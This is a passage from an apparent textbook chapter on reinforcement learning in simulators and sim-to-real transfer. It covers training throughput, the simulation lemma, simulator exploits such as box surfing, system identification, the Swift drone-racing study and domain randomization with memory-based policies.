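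Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) qualified this lesson in *UniLab*, which runs the physics on an ordinary workstation's CPU and the learning on its GPU. With PPO, which needs fresh data before each update, training took 109 minutes, against 111 and 120 minutes in two runs of a system that does everything on the GPU. With algorithms that tolerate slightly older data, UniLab was 3 to 10 times faster. The CPU could keep simulating while the GPU learned, and the program transferred the next batch in the background. When a GPU simulator was connected to the same program, simulation and learning competed for the chip and each cycle took longer. The old bottleneck therefore came from one processor waiting for the other, and sharing a chip is one way to avoid the wait.

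### A walking humanoid in 15 minutes

Training speed matters for transfer to real robots because the first attempt rarely works. Engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, correct the errors they find in the simulation and train again. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) shortened the training step for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, using one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

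They replaced PPO with FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 tuned for thousands of parallel copies of the simulation. Both learn a function Q, as DQN does, but they cannot compare every action because each joint can take any position in a range. Instead, they train a policy network to output actions with a high Q. TD3 explores by adding random noise to those actions. SAC gives the policy a bonus for staying random and adjusts its size during training.

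The robots had to follow speed and direction commands that changed every 10 seconds and were set to standing still a fifth of the time. They trained on a mix of flat and rough ground. The program varied friction, body mass, motor response and the delay before commands took effect, as well as the centre of mass for the G1. It also shoved the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. Both algorithms learned to walk under these conditions in 15 minutes and were well ahead of PPO at that point. PPO did especially badly with the frequent shoves.

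The policies then ran on real G1 and T1 robots. For a second task, copying recorded human movements, the team used four larger GPUs and 16,384 copies, and a real G1 performed a dance lasting more than two minutes. Videos document these trials, but there are no success rates, so transfer is possible but its reliability is unknown. The 15 minutes also don't include the time spent finding good settings. SAC normally trains two Q networks and uses the lower estimate, to counter the upward bias that also affects DQN. Seo and colleagues found that averaging the two worked better in their set-up, and they also had to adjust the discount factor, the exploration and the network design.

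Seo and colleagues found that training usually went faster with more updates per simulated step, and that slow simulation often became the bottleneck again on uneven ground. This weakens the case for PPO, which depends on fast simulation.

A second group, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported similar results in *FlashSAC*, which compared their own variant of SAC with PPO on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. Their variant cut training time from hours to minutes for a G1 that then walked in the real world. On tasks with few joints, such as four-legged walking or moving objects with a gripper, it did about as well as PPO.

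FlashSAC makes only two updates per 1,024 new transitions, a replay ratio of about 0.002, compared with 8 for BBF on Atari. But each update draws 2,048 transitions, so the algorithm uses each transition four times on average. Rudin and colleagues' PPO used each one five times. FlashSAC's data is older and more varied, because it samples from up to 10 million stored transitions produced by many past policies, while that PPO run learned only from the latest half-second of each robot's experience.

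### Starting from chosen states

A simulator can also make each simulated step more useful by starting episodes where there is most to learn. Rudin and colleagues did this by laying out squares of terrain side by side in increasing difficulty, with steps from 5 to 20 centimetres high. A robot that walked off its square started its next episode on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the commanded distance went back to an easier one. Robots that had mastered the hardest level went to a random level, so that the policy did not get worse on the easy ones.

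*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* uses simulator resets to solve exploration problems. The program saves the states that the agent visits. A certain share of episodes start from the normal beginning, and the rest start from the saved state whose value estimate is most uncertain. One measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several Q networks, and another is a rough count of how often the agent has visited similar states.

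In a test called Deep Sea, the agent descends through a 50 × 50 grid, moving left or right at each step. It earns a reward only if it goes right all 50 times, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. Random play succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Only one of four agents earned much more than zero reward in 300,000 steps without resets to saved states, but all four did significantly better with them. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, a fairly simple relative of DQN scored about 7,100 points with resets, compared with 4,753 for the average human.

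Resets help less where rewards are frequent. They made no difference for two of three agents on an easier pole-balancing task, or on the Atari game Venture. On another game, Pitfall, the learned policies scored nothing with or without resets, possibly because the screen shows only part of the game's state. Starting every episode from saved states also worked badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent seems to have forgotten how to play the opening.

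An engineer training a controller for a junction could save the simulation's state whenever a queue begins to block the junction upstream, and start a fifth of all episodes from these saved states. The controller would then train on jams in every batch, even if they occur only once a fortnight in normal traffic.

### Where more copies stop helping

Running more copies in parallel collects samples faster but does not reduce the number of samples the algorithm needs. Training time also falls by a smaller factor than the number of copies rises. Makoviychuk and colleagues trained the ant to a fixed score in about 1,000 seconds with 256 copies and 100 seconds with 8,192, so 32 times as many copies made training about 10 times faster. For the humanoid, using more than 4,096 copies made training slower and the gait worse.

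One reason is that the researchers kept the amount of data per update roughly constant, so more copies meant fewer consecutive steps from each. Rudin and colleagues found that robots learned less well with fewer than about 25 steps each (half a second), because the algorithm needs data on some of an action's consequences. When Makoviychuk and colleagues doubled the humanoid's steps per update, 8,192 copies worked as well as 4,096.

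Running too few copies also hurts learning, because consecutive moments of one robot's walk are similar. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of collecting 1,024 samples per update on ten Atari games. PPO did better with 128 copies taking 8 steps each than with 8 copies taking 128 steps each.

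Simulator copies that all start together also produce less varied experience than their number suggests. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) studied a robot arm that has 100 steps to stack one cube on another. If PPO updates after every 25 steps, the first batch contains only the reach for the cube, and the last contains only the end of the task. The policy then forgets one stage while it learns the next. A thousand simulated traffic junctions that all start at six in the morning would have the same problem, because the first batches would not include rush hour.

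Bharthulwar and colleagues measured how long PPO took to reach a 70% success rate. When all copies started at the same point in the task, the training time stopped falling at about 1,024 copies for the cubes, and it rose sharply at 6,144 copies for a humanoid carrying a box. When the copies started at different points, the time kept falling beyond 6,000 copies. Staggering the starts made little difference for humanoid walking, because the robots fall at random moments, which soon puts the copies out of step anyway.

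More copies can also raise the level at which learning stalls, if the run is long enough. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO often stalls because its policy changes too much after each noisy batch and jumps back and forth around a good solution. In their tests, limiting how much the policy could change got stalled agents improving again. More copies have a similar effect because each update uses more data, so the policy changes less per sample collected.

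They tested this on Kinetix, a large family of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the usual configuration, performance stalled before 10 billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 GPUs, it was still rising at a trillion steps, which would take one robot 634 years at 50 steps a second. The drawback is lower sample efficiency, because the policy changes less per sample and so improves more slowly per step. Their analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards, so it does not show that a million copies would help an agent find rare rewards.

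## How do a simulator's errors reach the policy?

Running thousands of copies of a simulator averages out random variation but not the simulator's errors, because every copy has the same ones. If simulated drivers start moving too soon after a light turns green, they do so in all 4,096 copies, and the policy adapts to this as readily as to the accurate parts of the simulation.

Aljalbout and colleagues group the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Their examples come from robots, but the same groups apply to traffic signals.

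### Where the errors come from

Dynamics covers how things move, and contact is one of its hardest parts to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators reduce this to a few contact points and a simplified friction law, so a gripper that holds an object firmly in simulation may drop it in reality.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one contact error to a single number. They tested LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with a robot's actions, on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. In one episode, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket although the robot was not touching it.

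The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected the can inside the basket's thin wall because a fixed threshold in its collision detection treated very small triangles as having no area. Over 99 such events, the typical overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which here meant moving the can at 5.4 metres per second. MuJoCo, another physics engine, spreads the correction over about 39 milliseconds. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 resting positions without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%.

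Soft ground takes a lot of computation to simulate, so walking robots often train on rigid, flat surfaces. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) report in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass.

Other errors in dynamics come from what the simulator leaves out or gets slightly wrong. Robot limbs bend and joints have play, but most simulators treat both as rigid. Friction and mass are hard to measure and change with wear, and a policy trained with the wrong values may overshoot its target. A battery's voltage drops under sudden load, so a robot that relies on full motor torque for a jump gets less than it did in simulation. Simulators also advance time in small steps, and the errors of each step can add up over a long task. Simulated people usually follow simple, fixed rules. A junction controller trained with drivers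 who never block the crossing could learn to send traffic towards an exit road that is already full.

Perception covers what the sensors report. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but real noise has more structure. A depth camera, for example, becomes less accurate with distance and loses whole patches at the edges of objects. A policy can learn to average out independent errors, but averaging does not help when the same error lasts a full second. Bao and colleagues describe policies that trained on the exact speed and joint angles of a two-legged robot and became brittle on the real machine, where these quantities are estimates that drift, arrive late and sometimes go missing.

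Actuation is the step from command to movement. Simulators often assume that a motor delivers exactly the torque the policy asks for. In a real motor, torque is proportional to the current i, which follows

L · di/dt = v − R·i − k·ω

Here v is the applied voltage, L and R are the inductance and resistance of the coil, ω is the motor's speed and k is a constant. The inductance makes the current lag behind the voltage, and the last term reduces the available torque as the motor turns faster. According to Bao and colleagues, a policy trained without these effects often issues commands that are too aggressive or badly timed, which destabilize the real robot. For this reason, Rudin and colleagues' training loop includes a small network that imitates the motors. The manufacturer's control software can add filters and limits that the simulator's author has no access to.

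Other parts of the system's design can also cause errors. Messages arrive late on a real robot, which can make its movement jerky. Engineers add safety stops, such as virtual walls that the arm may not cross, and a policy trained without them may not react sensibly. The reward in simulation can depend on exact contact forces, and a real robot that cannot measure those forces cannot compute the same reward. This matters most for methods that use the reward while the robot is running.

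### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much a simulator's errors can distort a policy's return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration.

Take one fixed policy. Let V(s) be its average return from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) the same in the simulator. P(s′|s) is the real probability of moving from s to s′ under this policy, and P̂(s′|s) is the simulator's version. Suppose that in every state the absolute differences between P and P̂, summed over all next states, come to at most ε_P, and that the average rewards R and R̂ differ by at most ε_R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is V_max = 1/(1 − γ). Then in every state

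|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P V_max / (2(1 − γ))

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

The same holds for V̂ with R̂ and P̂. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

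The difference in rewards is at most ε_R. In the sum that contains P − P̂, the differences add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Subtracting V_max/2 from every V(s′) therefore changes nothing, and what is left of V(s′) is at most V_max/2 in size. That sum contributes at most γ ε_P V_max/2. The final sum is an average of value differences, so it contributes at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest difference in any state. Together,

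Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P V_max/2 + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. Suppose the simulator's rewards are exact and ε_P is 0.01, which means that the simulator puts half a percent of the probability in the wrong place at each step. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 / 0.02 = 49.5, so this error could shift a policy's return by about half of V_max.

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in this term because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect every step after it. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs. An ε_R of 0.01 would add only 1 to the bound, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats reward errors as much less severe than transition errors.

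### When the bound is tight

If ε_P in the example rises to just over 0.02, the bound passes 100 and no longer says anything, since no return can be off by more than the whole scale. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh ε_P of probability at every step, even after most of the probability has already gone astray. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions of states. At least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

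|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

In the example this comes to 33.1 rather than 49.5. For very small errors the two bounds agree.

The new bound cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of environments that reaches it. In one, the agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, so the return is 100. In the other, it has a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward, and the return is 66.9. A simulator that leaves out one kind of fall would overestimate the return in this way. At 50 decisions a second, a 0.5% chance per step means a fall about every four seconds.

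Errors in practice usually do less damage than in Lobel and Parr's example, where every step has the same error in the same direction and the loss is total and permanent. A real simulator may be badly wrong in states that the policy never enters, but the lemma still uses the error in the worst state. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's error in the situations where its data were collected, plus a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected them. Many errors also replace one state with another of nearly equal value. For example, if a simulator predicts a queue of eleven cars instead of twelve, the return hardly changes.

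ε_P is a strict measure of error. Suppose the simulator and the real system are both deterministic, and the simulator places a robot's foot one millimetre from where it really lands. The two distributions then don't overlap, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 2, even though a millimetre rarely matters to a walking robot.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that sharper analysis will not close the gap, and that progress has to come from the choice of training objective for learned simulators.

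### Training favours policies that profit from errors

The lemma applies to a single fixed policy, but training compares many policies and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may score the best policy too low and the chosen one too high. In the example, the loss could be up to 66 out of 100.

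Choosing the policy with the highest simulated return also turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 50, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 62.5. With 10,000 policies, it will be about 69. The maximum in DQN's target has the same upward bias.

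Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimization bias*. They treat the physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, as uncertain, and train on n sets of values drawn at random. Let J(θ, ξ) be the return of the policy with weights θ under parameters ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n sets. The bias is

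b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where both maxima run over θ. It cannot be negative, for a simple reason. Let θ* be the policy that is best on average over all possible parameters. On any particular sample, the policy that scores highest must score at least as high as θ*, and averaging over samples preserves the inequality.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person about to be shot from a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible, without knowing which planet it is. After training on 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.9 metres of height, and it shrank as the number of draws grew.

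This result assumes that the real world is one more draw from the distribution used in training. If a simulator is consistently harsher than reality, for example because its floor is too slippery, it can underestimate how well a policy performs in the real world. An inflated score does harm when a poor policy wins because it benefits from a simulator error. In the example with 100 equal policies, the inflated score does no harm because the winner is as good as any other.

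Muratore and colleagues also tested two small balancing machines, one that tilts a plate to centre a ball and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single model, with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball. Policies trained on varied parameters mostly succeeded. The experiment does not show whether the failed policies had exploited an error in the model or merely could not tolerate one.

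*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found clearer signs of exploitation with the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh trained policies inside several versions of this simulator and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

| Simulator used for training | Return in that simulator | Episodes with a fall in the test |
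|---|---|---|
| Version released by its developers | 2.07 | 10% |
| Three versions rebuilt by Singh | 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13 | 100% |

The three policies that looked best in their own simulators all failed completely. The rebuilt versions had learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking that included no falls, and at most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in one. The failed policies also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those the developers' own walking policy produced. Singh simulated one robot with one gait, used short training runs on a laptop, and did not use a real robot.

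### Physics exploits on record

Engineers saw optimizers exploit simulators long before deep reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which randomly vary a set of designs and keep those that score best. The method differs from reinforcement learning, but it also searches for high scores in a simulator.

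In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam and jumped. The simulator computed motion over time with a simple method whose errors grew when parts moved quickly. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors gave them free energy and unrealistic speed. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

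In a later project, a team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the physics engine pushed them out again. This added energy, which made the robots vibrate across the floor.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number was too big for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

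The researchers fixed such faults when they found them. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories they found interesting from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied the exploits are but not how common.

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies after this.

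After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box beside a locked ramp and "surf" it to the shelter. The move action pushed an agent along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could carry the box along. Tech Monitor describes another trick, in which seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

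Box surfing came from the team's decision about how agents move, not from a fault in the physics engine, MuJoCo. Agents found it only after a very long search of 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps at 240 steps per episode. High throughput therefore gives an agent more opportunities to find rare flaws as well as more experience. Exploiting such a flaw does no damage in a game that stays in the simulator, but a robot that had learned to depend on it would fail in the real world.

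### Why more detail is not the answer

Zhou and colleagues fixed the PhysX threshold and ran LingBot-VA again. On five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, its successes rose from 89 to 98 in 100 attempts. On 39 other tasks, its successes went from 721 to 719 in 780 attempts. The unrepaired engine had been good enough for most tasks but misleading for a few, so a single accuracy figure cannot cover every use of a simulator.

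General improvements did not fix the problem. Giving the contact solver more iterations normally makes its answers more precise, but here the contact it was solving did not exist. The can still flew out in 90% of positions, and its speed nearly doubled, from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second. Limiting how fast the engine may push overlapping bodies apart did slow the can, but when Zhou and colleagues kept a limit of 1 metre per second on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

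Better predictions do not guarantee better policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo test model. All 18 then predicted that model's motion more accurately, both one step and eight steps ahead, but the policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh measured accuracy along recorded walks, whereas a policy in training spends much of its time in states that no recording contains. Because all 18 copies came from one model, the result may not apply to simulators built another way.

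More accurate solvers also lower throughput because they need more computation, and more detailed models have more parameters to measure. A soft-ground model with guessed values for stiffness and damping can be less accurate than a rigid-floor model. Bao and colleagues conclude that raising a simulator's fidelity is rarely enough on its own, because some parameters remain uncertain and some effects remain unmodeled. Antonova and Cruciani's robot did better with a simple simulator and added noise than with V-REP, which is consistent with that conclusion. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy can learn to tolerate the remaining differences.

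The proof of the simulation lemma suggests where accuracy matters most. Transition errors enter it only through the sum of (P − P̂)V, so a wrong transition matters when it leads to a state of very different value. At the junction, the drivers' delay after a green light is therefore worth measuring carefully, whereas the exact path of a left-turning car matters little as long as the queue clears at the right rate.

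## What makes a policy survive the move to the real world?

Every simulator has errors. A team can correct the simulator with measurements from the real system, or it can train a policy that tolerates the errors. Most successful projects do both. For robots, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first making the simulator as accurate as is reasonable and then training the policy to cope with the remaining errors.

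### Fitting the simulator to measurements

*System identification* means choosing a simulator's parameters so that it reproduces recordings of the real system. Engineers put the robot through a series of movements and record its commands and its motion. They then replay the commands in the simulator and change the parameters until the simulated motion matches. Bao and colleagues write the objective as

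θ*, Δ* = argmin Σₖ Σₜ ℓ( y_real(k, t), y_sim(k, t; θ, Δ) ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sums run over recordings k and time steps t. y is the measured data, such as joint angles or contact forces, and ℓ is a penalty for each mismatch. θ holds physical parameters such as masses and friction, and Δ is the delay before a command takes effect. The last term penalizes parameter values far from the starting guess θ₀, and each parameter can have its own weight. Without this term, fitting a noisy recording might produce an unrealistic mass.

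The recordings have to be varied enough to separate the effects of different parameters. At the junction, engineers might fit the delay before the first driver moves and the time each car then needs to cross. Four cars get through a 10-second green if the delay is 2 seconds and each car takes 2 seconds, but also if there is no delay and each car takes 2.5 seconds. Even a thousand recordings of 10-second greens couldn't distinguish the two, but a single 30-second green could, because it would let through 14 cars in the first case and 12 in the second. Roboticists design movements called excitation trajectories to separate parameters in the same way.

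Bao and colleagues list the parameters usually fitted, including centres of mass, motor friction, ground stiffness and sensor delays. Some need separate experiments. For Cassie, a two-legged robot with springy feet, researchers had to measure the feet's stiffness and damping before the simulator reproduced its contact with the ground. Fitting also gives an uncertainty for each parameter, which helps researchers decide how much to vary it in training.

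System identification takes a lot of work, and its results go out of date as parts wear. It also cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulated joints are rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make them flex, and the fit may compensate by giving some other parameter the wrong value.

### Learning what the simulator leaves out

A *residual model* adds the missing part. It leaves the simulator as it is and learns a correction to its predictions:

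f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

Here f gives the next state, and g is usually a neural network trained on the differences between simulated and recorded motion. The simulator already accounts for most of the movement, so g has less to learn than a network that predicts everything. Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models for the air forces on a fast quadcopter, for friction and flexing in a robot's joints, and for a soft arm driven by air pressure.

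An *actuator model*, like the small network in Rudin and colleagues' training loop, covers only the step from motor command to torque. It needs suitable recordings, which can be hard to get. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that some robots cannot measure the torque at their joints, and that engineers may have no working policy with which to collect the data.

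*Grounded action transformation*, a method from Hanna and colleagues, corrects the simulator through its inputs. It works as follows.

1. The current policy runs on the real robot, and engineers record what happens.
2. From these recordings, they train a model that predicts the real robot's next state from its present state and action.
3. They train an inverse model of the simulator, which finds the action that takes the simulated robot from one given state to another.
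4. Whenever the policy chooses an action in training, the first model predicts where the real robot would end up, and the inverse model finds the simulator action that leads there. The simulator carries out that action instead.
5. The policy continues training in this altered simulator and then returns to the real robot.

If a real arm moves only 8 degrees when commanded to move 10, the simulator receives a command of 8 when the policy outputs 10. The policy then learns to output 12.5 degrees when the arm needs to move 10. An earlier method, from Christiano and colleagues, leaves the simulator and the policy unchanged and uses a learned model to translate each of the policy's actions into the command that has the intended effect on the real robot.

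All these corrections depend on real recordings, which are expensive to collect. According to Bao and colleagues, the corrections often fail on a new task or outside the recorded conditions. This happened with Singh's simulated ANYmals when training took them far from the recorded walks.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used residual models to build Swift, a racing drone that beat human champions. Drone racing pilots steer quadcopters through a course of gates at speeds above 100 km/h, watching video from an onboard camera. Swift flew with its own sensors and computer, estimating its position, speed and orientation from camera images and motion sensors. A small policy network, with two layers of 128 units, turned these estimates into thrust and rotation commands. The team trained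 the network with PPO for 100 million steps on 100 simulated drones, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The team had already fitted the simulated air forces to real flights and modelled the battery's falling voltage, and the simulator's copy of the flight controller predicted motor commands to within 1%. They still collected more data to correct the simulator, flying the first policy on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. Comparing the recordings with the simulator revealed two kinds of error, which they modelled in different ways.

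The same state and thrust gave about the same error in acceleration, so the team could correct the simulator at any moment by averaging the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings.

The drone's estimates of its own position and speed had random errors that persisted over time. At high speed, the camera image blurs and the estimates drift. The team fitted a Gaussian process to these errors, a statistical model that can generate error curves that change smoothly over time, so the policy trained in simulation with estimates that drifted as the real ones did.

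Kaufmann and colleagues then trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. They did not randomize the drone's dynamics, although Aljalbout and colleagues list champion-level drone racing among the successes of domain randomization.

Swift raced three champions on a course of seven gates, over three laps of 75 metres.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
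| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup winner | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the course under ideal conditions. With realistic sensor errors or more accurate air forces, none of them could finish a lap, while Swift slowed down only a little. The test favoured Swift because it had trained with the same fitted model that produced the sensor errors. When the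 alternatives also got that model, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

The races show that less than a minute of real data can be enough for a policy to transfer well when conditions stay fixed. The team fitted the corrections to one track, which the pilots also had a week to practise on. Swift could not recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its perception fail. It had the advantage of reacting in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took only 30 images a second and theirs took 120. A second round of data and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first 50 seconds of data had produced nearly all the improvement this method could give.

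### Training across many simulators

Instead of making one simulator accurate, engineers can train the policy in many inaccurate ones. *Domain randomization* draws a new set of simulator properties ξ at the start of each episode, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

π* = argmax over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from a distribution ν

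If the policy does well across the whole distribution, the real system should be just one more case. Simulators that run thousands of copies at once suit the method because each copy can have its own ξ.

The objective is an average, so it gives no guarantee for any particular ξ. Suppose a robot falls if its speed in metres per second exceeds the floor's friction coefficient, and its return is its speed, or zero if it falls. If friction is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6, the best fixed speed is 0.4, and the robot never falls. If friction is drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 1.0, the best fixed speed is 0.5. The robot then falls on three floors in eight, but its average return is higher than at 0.2, the fastest speed that is safe on every floor. If the real floor has a friction of 0.45, the policy trained on the wider range falls, although that range includes 0.45.

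Bao and colleagues note that wide randomization ranges also require much more training data and can make the policy overly cautious or the problem too hard to learn. If the ranges are too narrow, they don't cover the real system. Engineers usually measure what they can and randomize the rest. For the ANYmal robot, researchers identified the core parameters and heavily randomized those that were hard to model, such as friction.

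Several methods set the ranges automatically. Akkaya and colleagues' program for the robot hand started with narrow ranges and widened them as the policy succeeded. Aljalbout and colleagues describe other methods that use recordings from the real robot to estimate the distribution.

The timing of the randomization also matters. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains robot hands on 16,384 simulated copies, each with its own fixed physical properties, including a hand friction between 0.2 and 1.0. Sensor noise, however, changes at every step. Random forces on the object, lost commands and hidden tracking markers start after 2,000 of the 40,000 training rounds and reach full strength at round 12,000, so the hand learns the basic skill first.

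### Why memory helps

The walking robot in the example would do better if it could test the floor before choosing its speed. A policy that receives only the latest observation often cannot distinguish a slippery floor from a rough one, whereas a policy with memory can compare its recent actions with what happened next. If the robot could work out the friction exactly, its average return across the wide range would be 0.6, nearly twice the 0.31 it gets at a fixed speed.

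In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out how much memory can help. They assume M possible simulators, one of which matches the real world, and a task of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. They measure how far a policy's real-world return falls short of the best possible return. Unlike the performance gap, this shortfall is large for any policy that does badly in the real world.

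Without memory, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, since the policy may keep making the same mistake. With memory, the best policy for the randomized simulators has a shortfall of at most about

D √(M³H)

times a constant and a logarithmic factor. D limits the average time needed to get from any state to any other. If the task becomes 100 times longer, the bound grows only about tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks to about a tenth. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the shortfall grows only with a power of the logarithm of H.

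The proof compares average returns. If some policy comes within C of the best return in each of the M simulators, the policy from domain randomization has an average shortfall of at most C, because its average return is the highest. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in the one simulator that matches the real world is at most M × C. To get a small C when the simulators clearly differ, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that do not fit the results and then acts optimally for the one that is left.

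The theory also shows when domain randomization can fail. D has to be finite, so every mistake must be reversible. A robot that breaks when it falls violates this, and the shortfall can then grow in proportion to H again. When the parameters vary continuously, no draw matches the real world exactly, and the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to it. Doubling the width of one range halves that probability, and doubling ten ranges divides it by 1,024. Policies may do far better in practice than this upper bound, but it agrees with the engineers' advice to measure first and randomize only what is uncertain.

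Experiments support this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) discusses earlier policies that turned objects in a Baxter robot's grip, the task Antonova and Cruciani studied. Those policies had no memory, which limited how far they could adapt to the real robot. The paper reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and did better on real hardware.

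OpenAI trained its cube-turning hand with varied friction and joint damping, using an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Makoviychuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this memory, and the LSTM did better. It reached 37 successful turns in a row in just under six hours, compared with about 17 hours for OpenAI's original. The speedup probably came more from the faster simulator than from the network. They compared the networks only in simulation, so the result shows that memory helps with varied physics but does not measure transfer to the real world.

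### Teachers, students and adaptation

A simulator contains information that a real robot cannot sense, such as the exact friction under each foot. *Teacher-student* training uses it in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with full access to this information. Then a student policy learns to copy the teacher's actions, using only a short history of the observations that the real robot's sensors would provide. Only the student runs on the robot. Copying is ordinary supervised learning, so the student avoids most of the trial and error.

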